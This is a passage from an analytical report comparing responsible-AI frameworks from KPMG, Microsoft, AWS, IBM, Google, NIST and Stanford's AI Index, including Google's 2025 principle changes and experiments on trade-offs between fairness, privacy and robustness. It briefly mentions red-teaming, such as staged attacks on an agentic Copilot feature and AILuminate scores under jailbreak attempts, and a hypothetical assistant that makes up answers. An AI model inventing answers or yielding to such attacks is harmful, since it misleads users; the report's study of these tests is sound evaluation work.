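KPMG (2026) reworded all ten definitions in April 2026. It calls the dimensions "ethical pillars" and has grouped them under three principles: human-centric, values-driven and trustworthy. The table shortens the current definitions.

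| Pillar | Group | Current definition | Main change from 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Human-centric | Tell people when they are dealing with AI, when AI generated content and when it influenced a decision | Used to call for a clear understanding of what happens in each system |
| Explainability | Human-centric | Give an understandable explanation of outputs, actions or decisions, suited to the audience | Actions and audience added |
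| Accountability | Human-centric | Govern systems with appropriate human oversight and to professional standards | No longer mentions law |
| Fairness | Values-driven | Mitigate bias and promote inclusive engagement | Used to say "reduce or eliminate" bias |
| Privacy | Values-driven | Comply with privacy and data protection law | Little change |
| Sustainability | Values-driven | Use AI only where its purpose warrants it, save energy and minimise carbon emissions | Test of purpose added |
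| Data | Trustworthy | Acquire and handle data in line with contracts and the law, and check its quality | Formerly "data integrity"; contracts and handling added |
| Reliability | Trustworthy | Perform consistently and with the desired precision within the intended scope | Little change |
| Security | Trustworthy | Safeguard against bad actors, misinformation and adverse events | Little change |
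| Safety | Trustworthy | Safeguard against harm to people, business, property and societal well-being | Societal well-being added |

The groups are not much of a guide to what the pillars cover. Privacy is in the values group although KPMG defines it purely as compliance with the law. Safety, the pillar most concerned with harm to people, is not in the human-centric group.

A KPMG executive told Energy Digital (2024) that the firm "added" fairness and sustainability while working on the framework, because earning trust takes more than avoiding harm. That is an odd reason to add fairness, since biased decisions are among the most familiar harms of AI. But the executive's account may explain why most of the other pillars resemble risks that a company's risk department already manages.

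### The law in KPMG's definitions

In 2023, KPMG mentioned the law in its definitions of three pillars, though it has never had a pillar for legal compliance. Under these definitions, companies should acquire data lawfully (data integrity), follow privacy and data protection law (privacy), and use human oversight to "comply with applicable laws and regulations" (accountability).

Only the accountability clause covered the law in general, and KPMG dropped it in 2026. If a shop's chatbot misinforms customers about their right to return faulty goods, the shop may be breaking consumer law, even if it obtained its data lawfully and kept its customers' details private. This would have been a failure of accountability under the 2023 wording. An assessor using the current wording could still call the chatbot unreliable, but none of the pillars would prompt anyone to ask whether it was legal.

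KPMG replaced the clause with "standards of professional responsibility and quality". Professional standards for accountants already include obeying the law, so KPMG may consider the duty covered. But a client that copied the list would not be bound by those standards, and might need a separate entry for lawfulness, as some government frameworks have. Clients could also find either version, because KPMG's US website still had the 2023 definitions in May 2026.

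### Pillars that are hard to tell apart

The 2023 definitions of transparency and explainability were difficult to separate, because people can hardly understand clearly what is happening in a system without some explanation of it. The new wording mostly fixes this. An insurer meets the transparency pillar by labeling its chatbot as AI, and the explainability pillar by being able to tell a customer why the chatbot turned down a claim.

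KPMG reduced the overlap between transparency and explainability partly by dropping some content from its definition of transparency. The 2023 definition would have covered a model card, but the current one covers only the fact that AI is in use. Explainability is about particular outputs, actions and decisions, so neither pillar requires a company to publish the known limits of its system.

Safety usually means protecting people from an AI system, while security means protecting the system from attackers. KPMG roughly follows this division but puts misinformation and "adverse events" under security. A medical chatbot has a security problem if attackers plant false documents among its sources. If it makes up a dangerous dose with no attacker involved, that is a safety problem because the patient is in danger. But the made-up dose is also misinformation, and poisoning a patient would be an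 adverse event, so a hospital could reasonably log the incident under both pillars. KPMG increased this overlap in 2026 by adding societal well-being to safety, since false information can also harm society.

Data and reliability are more like cause and effect. An accounting assistant trained on last year's tax rates will be unreliable because it will give wrong answers this year. An auditor can still check the two separately by inspecting the data before training and the answers afterwards.

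The data and privacy pillars now overlap more with each other than either does with reliability. KPMG extended the data pillar from acquiring data lawfully to handling it lawfully, so it now covers almost everything the privacy pillar requires for personal data. A company that kept customer records longer than the law allows would fail both.

### The lists of Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Google

Microsoft's *Principles and approach* has six dimensions, which the company calls principles:

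- fairness
- reliability and safety
- privacy and security
- inclusiveness
- transparency
- accountability

Microsoft pairs each of its principles with a question for designers. For reliability and safety, it asks them to consider how a system might work well in different conditions, "including ones that it wasn't originally intended for". KPMG's reliability pillar covers only a system's intended scope. If a translation tool designed for business letters garbled a patient's medical notes, it could therefore satisfy KPMG's definition but fall short of Microsoft's.

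*Responsible AI: From principles to practice*, from AWS, lists eight "dimensions": fairness, explainability, privacy and security, safety, controllability, veracity and robustness, governance, and transparency. Controllability means having ways to monitor and steer a system, and veracity means its outputs are correct. Governance, which AWS defines as following best practices across the supply chain, is a process, although AWS describes all eight dimensions as technical properties of AI systems.

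The other Amazon list, in AWS's *Responsible AI Lens* (2025), a guide for teams building AI applications, has ten dimensions because it separates privacy from security and veracity from robustness. AWS also moved the handling of "adversarial inputs", which are designed to make a system fail, from veracity and robustness in the list of eight to security in the list of ten. A team that tests its chatbot with hostile prompts would therefore file the results differently depending on which list it used.

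*What is responsible AI?* (Stryker, 2024), on IBM's website, describes the company's framework, which has several layers. It begins with three principles: technology should augment human capabilities, rest on responsible data governance, and be open and transparent. It then lists four "pillars" (transparency, fairness and human value alignment, robustness, and privacy) and three "impact dimensions" (human agency and trust, societal well-being, and environmental sustainability). Governance is a separate component that connects the rest to everyday work.

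Of the five companies, IBM comes closest to separating qualities of a system from goals for society and from processes. Its framework still has some repetition, since transparency is both a principle and a pillar. It has three principles, four pillars and three impact dimensions, so it could be counted as a short list or as a list of ten.

Google's *AI Principles* have only three headings: "bold innovation", "responsible development and deployment" and "collaborative progress, together". The second covers nearly everything the other companies list, including human oversight, safety research, testing, unfair bias, privacy and security. The other two are mainly about making progress with AI and sharing it. Google says on its policy website that it sees responsibility as both reducing risks and improving people's lives. Other frameworks also include benefits to society, but seldom give them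 so much of the list.

The table matches the five companies' current lists by content, using Amazon's list of eight. "Responsible development" stands for Google's second principle.

| Subject | KPMG | Microsoft | AWS | IBM | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair treatment | Fairness | Fairness; inclusiveness | Fairness | Fairness and human value alignment | Responsible development |
| Disclosure | Transparency | Transparency | Transparency | Transparency | No mention |
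| Reasons for outputs | Explainability | Transparency | Explainability | Transparency | No mention |
| Working as intended | Reliability | Reliability and safety | Veracity and robustness | Robustness | Responsible development |
| Preventing harm | Safety | Reliability and safety | Safety | No separate entry | Responsible development |
| Resisting attack | Security | Privacy and security | Privacy and security; veracity and robustness | No separate entry | Responsible development |
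| Personal data | Privacy; data | Privacy and security | Privacy and security | Privacy; responsible data governance | Responsible development |
| Human control | Accountability | Accountability | Controllability | Human agency and trust | Responsible development |
| Environment | Sustainability | No entry | No entry | Environmental sustainability | No entry |

None of the companies lists lawfulness separately. AWS tells public sector customers that responsible AI is at its heart about "respecting the rule of law, human rights" and several other values, but the law is not among the same eight dimensions it then lists for them.

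Microsoft's combined entries can hide the same sort of gap as UNESCO's. An employer might record everything its staff type and store the recordings with excellent encryption. KPMG's list would show good security and terrible privacy as separate results, but under Microsoft's "privacy and security" the employer could report only the encryption. Similarly, an image generator that produces abusive pictures every time a user asks for them is reliable in the sense of being consistent, but it isn't safe. Microsoft's training material defines safety and reliability separately, so an assessor using its list could score them separately.

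### Google's change of principles in February 2025

Google's current list replaced a more specific one. Google published seven principles in June 2018, after employees had protested against one of its military contracts. AI should:

1. be socially beneficial
2. avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias
3. be built and tested for safety
4. be accountable to people
5. incorporate privacy design principles
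6. uphold high standards of scientific excellence
7. be made available for uses that accord with the principles

Google then listed four kinds of AI that it would not design or deploy: technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, and technologies whose purpose violates international law and human rights.

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced its seven principles with three and removed all four exclusions. It kept the general test that likely benefits should substantially outweigh foreseeable risks and added respect for intellectual property.

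Google also dropped some less noticed promises. Its 2018 accountability principle committed it to designing systems that gave people "relevant explanations, and appeal". The current text retains feedback and human oversight but doesn't mention explanations or appeals. Google also removed its commitment to give people notice and a chance to consent to the use of their data. These changes could matter more than the one about weapons to someone refused a service by an automated system.

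Manyika and Hassabis (2025), in *Responsible AI: Our 2024 report and ongoing work*, gave Google's reasons. James Manyika leads research, technology and society at Google, and Demis Hassabis heads its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. They wrote that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology used by billions of people. The G7 and the International Organization for Standardization had also published common frameworks. Manyika and Hassabis pointed to global competition over AI as well, and argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together to support national security.

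They did not mention the removal itself. Three US senators made this complaint in a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (Senator Markey's office, 2025). They also objected that promising to "pursue AI responsibly" is vague and leaves unclear which technologies Google will or won't develop. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) calls the new reference to human rights "almost meaningless". The old text ruled out technologies whose purpose contravened human rights. In the new one, Google promises oversight and due diligence that take account of human rights and international law, but also of social responsibility and "user goals". Google does not specify what happens when the goals of a user, such as an army, conflict with human rights.

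In *Google’s Shameful Decision to Reverse its Ban on AI for Weapons* (2025), Matt Mahmoudi of Amnesty International called the decision a "dangerous precedent." Computer Weekly reported Amnesty's warning that Google could now sell products for mass surveillance and choosing military targets. Human Rights Watch concluded that voluntary guidelines are inadequate and that enforceable law has to replace them, according to OdishaBytes' *Google’s Willingness To Develop AI For Weapons Raises Concerns* (2025).

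Google's reasons explain the removal of the weapons clause reasonably well, since a company that thinks democracies need strong AI for their defence would have trouble refusing to work on weapons for them. The same reasons explain the other removals poorly, because a democracy that respects human rights does not need surveillance that violates international norms. Google could have supported such a democracy's national security and still ruled out that kind of surveillance.

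The critics' case also has a weak point, because the 2018 exclusions were looser than people tend to remember. Google allowed itself to proceed with harmful technologies if the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. The weapons clause depended on a technology's "principal purpose or implementation", so it might not have covered a general-purpose model. Google also said from the start that it would keep working with the military in other areas. But the exclusions gave staff and outsiders definite commitments to hold the company to.

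The change has since had practical effects. In 2026 Google signed a contract that lets the US military use its models in classified work for any lawful government purpose, the same standard that Anthropic refused. The contract rules out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control, according to 王 (2026), in *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*, a Chinese account of a BBC report. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, resigned in October over the company's military contracts. Andreas Kirsch, a colleague who had left earlier that month, told the BBC that Google seems to have no right to veto the military's uses of its AI and little knowledge of them.

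Google replied that it checks such contracts against its AI Principles, which are now easier to satisfy. The 2018 list included a promise not to develop AI for use in weapons, so a reviewer would have had to explain how a contract that leaves room for autonomous weapons fits with that promise. Under the current principles, the reviewer has to decide whether the oversight is "appropriate".

### How companies use their lists

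Reviewing products is one of the main uses of these principles. Microsoft's internal rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard, turns its principles into requirements for product teams. The company also sends some features to a "Sensitive Use" review, including one that lets its Copilot assistant remember information about a user between conversations. For a feature that lets Copilot carry out tasks on websites, the team staged realistic attacks, added layers of protection and released a preview before the full launch.

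Microsoft bases its case studies on its own principles and on the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Google bases its annual responsible AI report on the same framework, although Google (2026) writes that its AI Principles still guide the work. A list of three or six values is easy to remember, but it doesn't give engineers the steps they need to test a product.

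The lists also help companies sell products. AWS presents its eight dimensions on the same page as the products that address them. A customer worried about safety can buy Bedrock Guardrails, a filter that AWS advertises as blocking up to 88% of harmful content, and one worried about fairness or explainability can buy SageMaker Clarify. In its guidance for customers, AWS explains the dimensions largely through their commercial value. It says that fairness matters because a system's dealings with customers "reflect your brand values", and that the dimensions together bring "sustainable competitive advantages".

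KPMG's *Building trust in AI* similarly describes a set of paid advisory services guided by the framework, and KPMG (2025) printed the ten pillars in a sales sheet for its AI governance service. The pillars also apply to KPMG's own staff, whom it trains to use AI responsibly.

Commercial interests probably affect what goes into the lists, although none of the companies has published enough about its drafting to prove it. One sign is the wording of KPMG's current definitions, which call for "reasonable" disclosures, "appropriate levels" of oversight and a "desired" level of precision. A firm with clients in many industries and countries could hardly set one standard for all of them, but somebody then has to decide what is reasonable for each client, which is a service KPMG sells.

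The lists' omissions may also reflect commercial interests. None of the five current lists includes remedies for people harmed by a system, which the EU's expert group put under accountability. Remedies cost money, and a supplier that promised them might also invite claims against its customers. Other omissions may have more innocent explanations. AWS has no sustainability dimension, but its general cloud guidance already covers the subject, and AWS says the AI dimensions are meant to complement that guidance.

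AWS also tells customers to treat everything in its guide as "considerations, not recommendations or requirements", and not to use it as a checklist for compliance or assurance. A customer that went through all ten dimensions would understand its risks better, but would have no evidence from AWS that its system met any standard.

### What companies say they follow

Surveys suggest that companies pay more attention to laws and formal standards than to general principles. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) contains results from McKinsey's survey of business leaders, who picked the rules that influence their organisations' decisions on responsible AI:

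| Rule or standard | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | 65% | 60% |
| EU AI Act | 41% | 43% |
| ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI | Not asked | 36% |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Not asked | 33% |
| US presidential executive order on AI | 19% | 21% |
| OECD AI Principles | 21% | 16% |
| None of these | 17% | 12% |

The most cited rule is therefore a data protection law that applied years before generative AI became popular. The OECD principles, the only entry made up of broad values like those in most ten-dimension frameworks, came last among the named options. (The OECD is an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.)

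Like the maturity scores from the same survey, these figures leave out China and depend on what executives say about their own organisations. The two standards were new options in 2025, so the figures can't show that their influence grew. Adding them may also have drawn some answers away from the OECD principles and from "none of these". The named options did not include UNESCO's Recommendation or any company's framework, so the results don't show how many organisations use a list like KPMG's. Being influenced by a rule can also involve very little, such as asking lawyers about the GDPR once.

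*Responsible AI in practice* (2026), by Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, examined what 2,972 companies in 11 sectors had disclosed, mostly in public documents such as annual reports and privacy policies. Only 13% said that they align their AI strategy with a formal governance framework, and 53% of those, about 200 companies or 7% of the whole sample, named the EU AI Act. 44% announced that they had an AI strategy and 40% reported oversight by the board or a committee, but 12% reported a policy to ensure that a human oversees AI systems.

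A large language model read the documents and filled in an answer only where it found clear evidence. Analysts checked at least 10% of the sample, and companies could correct or add to their entries. This method gives companies less room to flatter themselves, but it measures only what they disclose. A company that follows the NIST framework closely but never mentions it in public would not count towards the 13%. The sample favours large companies and industries where AI poses more risk to workers. The researchers also left out companies with too little public information, so those that remain may disclose more than companies in general.

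The difference between 43% and 7% for the EU AI Act is therefore not very surprising. An executive can tick a box in a survey without consequences, while investors and regulators can check a public statement of alignment. The two studies also covered different companies. In both, however, companies named binding European law more often than any set of voluntary principles, though those that must obey the AI Act have little choice about "aligning" with it.

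## Layered frameworks from NIST and the Stanford AI Index

A flat list gives every dimension the same rank, even if one depends on another or contains it. Two American frameworks handle overlap by arranging their dimensions. NIST, the US government's standards agency, shows its seven dimensions in a diagram, with one as the base and another running up the side. Stanford's AI Index sorts its fourteen dimensions into three layers.

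### The base and the vertical box

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a voluntary guide that Congress requested in a 2020 law. It separates qualities from processes more clearly than most company lists do. Part 1 describes the framework's dimensions, which are seven "characteristics" of trustworthy AI. Part 2 describes four functions for an organisation to carry out: govern, map, measure and manage.

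The table follows *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), NIST's chapter on the characteristics of trustworthy AI. The last column gives one overlap for each characteristic, taken from NIST's wording.

| Characteristic | What NIST means by it | Where it overlaps |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Evidence shows that the system meets the requirements of its intended use, and it keeps performing as required | Includes robustness, which involves limiting harm in unexpected settings (safety) |
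| Safe | It does not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions | Depends partly on clear information for deployers (transparency) |
| Secure and resilient | It keeps out unauthorised users and withstands unexpected events | Resilience "relates to robustness" (reliability) |
| Accountable and transparent | People who interact with the system can get information about it and its outputs | Relates to all the others |
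| Explainable and interpretable | People can learn how the system works and what its outputs mean | Supports transparency |
| Privacy-enhanced | It helps to safeguard people's autonomy, identity and dignity | Privacy risks can affect security, bias and transparency |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Its makers and users address harmful bias and discrimination | Measures of accuracy may include results for separate groups (reliability) |

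NIST treats "valid and reliable" as the base for the other characteristics because it considers it a necessary condition of trustworthiness. A scanner that misses half of all tumours is no use to a hospital, however well it protects patients' data or explains its results. Fairness wouldn't mean much either, since equal error rates would only show that the scanner is just as unreliable for every group.

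"Accountable and transparent" is a vertical box because it relates to all the other characteristics. NIST notes that a transparent system isn't necessarily accurate, private, secure or fair, but that it is hard to tell whether an opaque system has these qualities. Transparency is therefore partly a way to check the other characteristics, for example through the error rates in a model card.

However, the diagram doesn't show how to resolve conflicts. NIST accepts that organisations may have to trade accuracy against interpretability, and it doesn't give accuracy priority for being part of the base. NIST also says that accuracy and robustness, which are both in the base, can be in tension. It leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement, so the base has no fixed minimum standard.

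NIST separates transparency from explainability more clearly than UNESCO does. Transparency can show "what happened" in a system, explainability "how" it reached a decision, and interpretability "why", including what the decision means to the user. If a bank's model turns down a loan, a log of the application, the model version and the result would show what happened. An account of how the model combines income and debts would explain how it reached the decision, and telling the applicant that their debts are too high for their income would explain why.

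Accountability gets less attention. NIST writes that accountability presupposes transparency but never defines the term, and most of the entry the two share is about information. A company could follow nearly all of that entry and still have nobody who answers for the system's effects. Part 2 covers this further under the govern function.

### A revision in progress

In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. NIST was still working on the revised version in August 2026.

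The seven headings could stay the same after these deletions. NIST's chapter on the characteristics doesn't mention misinformation or climate change, although its account of fairness does include "equality and equity". The deletions seem more likely to affect Part 2, which covers the environmental impact of AI systems and the diversity of the teams that assess risks. Arnold & Porter's *America’s AI Action Plan* (2025), a law firm's guide, warns that organisations relying on the framework may have to supplement it if they want protection against the risks it no longer names. For instance, a company could still test a chatbot for false answers under "valid and reliable", but it would need its own reason to check whether people were using the chatbot to spread falsehoods.

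NIST has added "profiles" that adapt the framework to particular uses. Its web page *AI Risk Management Framework* lists a generative AI profile from July 2024 and an April 2026 concept note for a critical infrastructure profile.

The framework's name may change too. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* (2026) that existing legal definitions stay the same for now. NIST's topic page on AI, last modified the day after the order, is titled *Super intelligence* but still lists the "AI Risk Management Framework".

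### NIST's terms beside Japan's

NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists crosswalks between NIST's framework and guidance from Singapore and South Korea, as well as international standards. It also lists two crosswalks that NIST made with Japan's AI Safety Institute, one on terminology and one on concepts, which compare the framework with the 2024 version of Japan's guidelines for business.

The table below summarises the terminology in NIST's *Crosswalk 1*. The last column is a judgement based on the wording of the definitions, because NIST and the Japanese institute set them side by side without grading them.

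| NIST's term | Japan's definition | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Maintaining performance in varied conditions, and avoiding significantly wrong decisions about unrelated events | Close |
| Security | Maintaining confidentiality, integrity and availability | Close |
| Safety | Not harming people's lives, bodies and property | Close |
| Fairness | Trying to end discrimination, and judging whether unavoidable bias is acceptable | Partial: only NIST divides bias into kinds |
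| Reliability | Working satisfactorily for the requirements, including accurate output | Partial: no period of time |
| Accuracy | Working satisfactorily for the requirements | Partial: no comparison with true values |
| Transparency | Providing appropriate information and making systems verifiable, within reason | Partial: only Japan includes verifiability |
| No definition (accountability) | Ensuring traceability and taking actual and legal responsibility | None |
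| Validation | No definition | None |
| Resilience | No clear mention | None |
| Explainability and interpretability | No definitions | None |
| Privacy | No definition | None |
| No definition | Human-centric; education and literacy; fair competition; innovation | None |

The partial match on accuracy could mislead a company that uses both frameworks. NIST defines accuracy as closeness to the true values, which an engineer can express as a number. In Japan's guidelines, accuracy means satisfying the requirements, and reliability means almost the same thing. If a client asks for a transcription service that gets 85% of words right, one that gets 86% right is accurate in the Japanese sense. Under NIST's definition, its accuracy depends on how closely the transcript matches what was said, and 14% of the words are still wrong.

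Japan's guidelines sometimes include a duty without defining the term for it. They have a dimension for privacy but never define the word, and they expect companies to provide explanations as part of transparency. By contrast, Japan's entries on fair competition and innovation have no counterpart among NIST's characteristics, because they describe a market and a society.

NIST's *Crosswalk 2*, which covers concepts, makes the two frameworks look much more alike. It compares them on 39 topics, from documentation to human oversight, and lists "No differences noted" for 33. According to a footnote, this means that nobody identified a major conceptual difference, not that none exists. For example, "Secure and resilient" is one of the 33, although the terminology crosswalk found no clear mention of resilience in the Japanese guidelines. The reference for that topic also seems wrong, because it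 leads to Japan's principle on education and literacy instead of the one on security.

The differences in the comparison are usually ones of emphasis. For example, NIST recommends hostile testing by "red teams" to manage the risk of attacks, while Japan's guidelines suggest incentives for reporting problems after release.

The concepts crosswalk also shows how NIST deals with overlap in practice. It links every topic to numbered steps in Part 2 of NIST's framework. All seven characteristics share six of these steps, including the ones for understanding a system's context and choosing metrics. But each also has at least one measurement step of its own, such as Measure 2.6 for safety, 2.7 for security, 2.10 for privacy and 2.11 for fairness. An organisation can therefore do much of the preparation once, then produce seven separate sets of results.

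None of NIST's seven characteristics is specifically about law. NIST mentions it briefly under "accountable and transparent", where it says developers should follow intellectual property law when they use training data. The crosswalk links "legal and regulatory" to two steps under govern, one under map and one under manage, but none under measure, perhaps because lawfulness is hard to score.

### Fourteen dimensions in three layers

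The AI Index's chapters on responsible AI in 2024 and 2025 covered four areas: privacy and data governance, transparency and explainability, security and safety, and fairness. The ten dimensions in the 2024 chapter belonged to the company survey. For 2026, Stanford HAI expanded the four areas to fourteen dimensions in three layers. Nine dimensions cover what AI systems should achieve, three cover how organisations manage risks, and two cover how organisations ensure responsibility, oversight and redress.

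| Layer | Dimension | Shortened definition |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Core function and behaviours | Validity and reliability | Acceptable performance within a particular scope, with evidence |
| 1 | Privacy | Confidentiality, consent and control over personal data |
| 1 | Data stewardship | Data quality, origin and lawful use |
| 1 | Fairness and bias | No unjustified discrimination or systematic disadvantage |
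| 1 | Transparency and auditability | Disclosure to the people concerned, and inspection by authorised parties |
| 1 | Explainability | Understandable reasons for outputs |
| 1 | Autonomy and human agency | Informed choices, free of undue manipulation |
| 1 | Environmental sustainability | Limits on energy use, emissions and other impacts |
| 1 | Factuality and truthfulness | Correct outputs and honest uncertainty |
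| 2. System integrity and risk controls | Security | Protection against cyber threats and misuse |
| 2 | Safety | Analysis and management of risks to people, the environment and political systems |
| 2 | Robustness | Continued performance despite changes, attacks and failures |
| 3. Governance, accountability and enforcement | Accountability and liability | Clear responsibility, so that organisations can investigate and remedy harm |
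| 3 | Human oversight and contestability | Human involvement, appeals and redress |

Splitting areas that were previously combined prevents a good transparency result from hiding a poor explainability result. But most of the overlap between categories remains, and there is some new overlap.

In the first layer, the dimension "validity and reliability" overlaps with "factuality and truthfulness". Stanford HAI defines factuality as "the accuracy and reliability of AI system outputs", so reliability is part of both dimensions. If a company tests a legal research assistant on questions with known answers, the score belongs under both. The chapter also mixes the two, presenting a feature called "Belief vs. Fact: Benchmarking Reliability" alongside its tests of factuality.

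Factuality is still worth keeping because it includes expressing uncertainty, which ordinary accuracy scores don't capture. Suppose two assistants each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. For the other 20, one responds "I don't know" and the other makes up answers. Their accuracy scores are the same, but a lawyer could rely on the first far more safely.

The AI Index puts reliability and robustness in separate layers, but the boundary between them is still unclear. Its example of reliability is a team that sets targets for accuracy and failure before launch, then monitors the system to check that it keeps meeting them. Robustness means continuing to work when conditions change, "with testing, monitoring, and safe fallbacks". If a shop's demand forecasts get worse during a heatwave, the same monitoring record would show a failure of both. NIST avoids the question of where to put such a record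 by making robustness part of its base.

Categories within the second layer also overlap. Stanford HAI's example of safety is an industrial control system that engineers subject to penetration tests, simulated attacks and sensor failures, and that switches to manual control when something looks wrong. The same example would illustrate security or robustness equally well.

Layers work better for human agency and human oversight. The EU's expert group combined them in one requirement, while the AI Index puts agency in the first layer and oversight in the third. The example of agency is a well-being chatbot that makes clear it is not human and avoids telling people to make life-changing decisions. The example of oversight is an employer that has a person review every rejection by an AI screening tool and lets candidates ask for another look. Agency describes how a system treats people, and oversight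 describes what an organisation does about it, so a chatbot could manipulate its users even if its maker handled appeals very well. The two overlap only where a system replaces someone's decision, which limits agency and raises the question of who can override the system.

Redress falls under two categories in the third layer. Accountability covers investigating and remedying harm, and its example includes compensation. Oversight covers "access to effective redress", so a complaints office would count towards both.

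Some categories also don't quite fit the titles of their layers. Data stewardship is listed among the things AI systems should achieve, but it is mostly a set of processes, such as tracking where data came from and reviewing it before retraining. Auditability likewise depends on the records an organisation keeps.

Lawfulness is no longer a separate entry. Parts of it are in data stewardship (lawful use), fairness (civil rights) and accountability (legal liability), so it spans at least two layers. The third layer has "enforcement" in its title, but neither of its dimensions requires anyone to check that a use of AI is legal.

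The new framework has had less effect on the evidence. Stanford HAI admits there is little data for matching AI systems to the fourteen dimensions. The chapter's main sections on particular dimensions cover data governance for privacy, fairness and bias, transparency, and security and safety, nearly the same four areas as earlier editions.

### What happened when researchers improved one dimension

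Dimensions that overlap can still conflict, as several experiments have found. In *Quantifying the Trade-Offs Between Dimensions of Trustworthy AI*, Kemmerzell and Schreiner (2024) studied fairness, explainability, privacy and robustness. According to Stanford HAI, they trained image classification models on four sets of facial data, tried to improve one dimension at a time, and measured the effect on the others.

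| Training method | What improved | What got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy, which adds noise during training | Privacy, on all four datasets | Explainability, fairness and accuracy, with accuracy down by as much as 33 percentage points |
| Adaptations to improve fairness | Fairness, but only on the most unbalanced dataset | Explainability and robustness |
| More varied training images, to improve robustness | Robustness, explainability and accuracy | Privacy and fairness, slightly |

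None of these methods improved all four dimensions, but their side effects varied greatly in size, and using more varied images did fairly little harm. This result is more hopeful than the AI Index's headline finding that training techniques aimed at one dimension "consistently degraded others".

The drawback of differential privacy in this experiment follows from how the method works. The noise has to be strong enough to hide the influence of any one person's record, so patterns that depend on only a few records tend to disappear first. People from small groups are then more likely to get wrong answers. The position paper *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) cites the same conflict, warning that differential privacy can amplify bias.

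*Empirical Analysis of Privacy-Fairness-Accuracy Trade-offs in Federated Learning* (2025), by Wasif and colleagues, looked at this problem in federated learning, where several institutions train a model together. Each institution trains on its own data and shares only updates to the model, so a hospital never has to hand over its patients' scans. The updates can still leak information, so researchers add further protection.

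Wasif and colleagues used four datasets, including brain scans for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease and records of credit card fraud. Stanford HAI reports that stronger differential privacy cut the accuracy of Alzheimer's diagnosis by 14.8 percentage points. Institutions with a lot of data could absorb the noise that differential privacy adds, but smaller hospitals with less data could not, and their missed diagnoses rose by 21.4%. NIST had already written in 2023 that protecting privacy can reduce accuracy where data is sparse and so affect fairness.

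Two other methods, which use encryption instead of noise, kept fairness more stable but needed two to three times as much computing power. So the hospitals could avoid some of the conflict between privacy and fairness, but they would use more energy, which counts against sustainability in the AI Index's list. The methods also protect against somewhat different dangers, so a hospital might need both. Encryption can hide the updates while the hospitals combine them, and differential privacy limits what someone could later learn about a patient from the finished model.

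In the chapter's remaining study, Cecchini and colleagues (2024) scored eleven finished language models on robustness, accuracy and avoiding toxic content, according to Stanford HAI. GPT-4 scored highest for robustness (0.91 out of 1) and accuracy (0.67), while the much smaller Llama 2 7B scored highest for avoiding toxicity (0.98). Mistral 7B did well on robustness but scored only 0.39 for avoiding toxicity.

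This is weaker evidence of a tradeoff, because the researchers did not change a model and observe the result. Mistral's developers may have put less work into making their model refuse toxic requests. The models are also several generations old. The study still shows that a buyer who chose a model by its robustness score would have learned little about its toxicity.

All three studies used particular tasks and methods, so their percentages shouldn't be applied to other systems. Stanford HAI gives a similar caveat but still concludes that improving one dimension tends to worsen another.

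### Why overlapping dimensions need separate measures

Reliability and fairness share a lot of evidence, since both depend on error rates, but the experiments show that a change can affect them quite differently. An assessor therefore cannot safely measure one dimension and infer another, even when the two overlap.

Suppose two hospitals share a diagnostic model. It is right for 90% of the 900 patients at the large hospital and 80% of the 100 at the small one, so its overall accuracy is 89%. The hospitals then add differential privacy, and accuracy falls to 88% at the large hospital and 58% at the small one. Overall accuracy drops only four points, to 85%, but the gap between the hospitals grows from 10 points to 30. An assessor could calculate these figures from one test, but overall accuracy belongs under reliability and the gap under fairness. Reporting only overall accuracy would make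 the loss from adding privacy protection look small.

Combined entries have the same weakness. In Kemmerzell and Schreiner's experiment, differential privacy made models less explainable. A company that used it and published a thorough account of its method would also become more transparent. The two changes could cancel out in a joint score for "transparency and explainability".

An average across the whole framework would be even worse, because it can hide a low score. A system with 95 for privacy and 35 for fairness has the same average as one with 65 for both. NIST writes that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", which implies paying attention to the lowest score, and finding that score requires measuring each dimension. NIST acknowledges that these measurements only reveal a tradeoff. Somebody still has to decide what to do about it, and NIST wants them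 to be open about the decision and able to justify it.

*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* examines every pair among five aspects of trustworthy AI and argues that researchers should stop improving one or two in isolation. Five aspects make ten pairs, but NIST's seven characteristics make 21 and the AI Index's fourteen dimensions make 91, which is too many for most organisations to study one by one. A team can instead measure all fourteen dimensions before and after a change to see which ones moved, even if it didn't know they were connected.

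AILuminate, a safety test for language models, does something like this for two closely related dimensions. According to Stanford HAI, AILuminate's testers give each model one safety score for normal use and another for when users try to get around its protections. Most models rated "good" or "very good" in normal use, but nearly all scored lower under attack, some by a full grade or more. A single safety score would have hidden how much each model's safety depended on well-behaved users.

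Measuring each dimension separately takes more work, and the tests for some dimensions aren't ready. Kemmerzell, Schreiner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards a Better Understanding of Evaluating Trustworthiness in AI Systems* that putting requirements such as fairness into practice includes evaluating how far a system fulfils them. Stanford HAI found no standardised data for tracking fairness, privacy or explainability over time, and these are three of the four dimensions in the facial data experiment.

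## Sorting practices and measures into overlapping categories

Even when dimensions are arranged in layers, someone has to assign each practice, such as a bias audit or training course, to a dimension, and a practice that fits two dimensions may be counted twice. This happens in the Stanford and Accenture survey, whose full questionnaire is public.

### Four practices that appear twice

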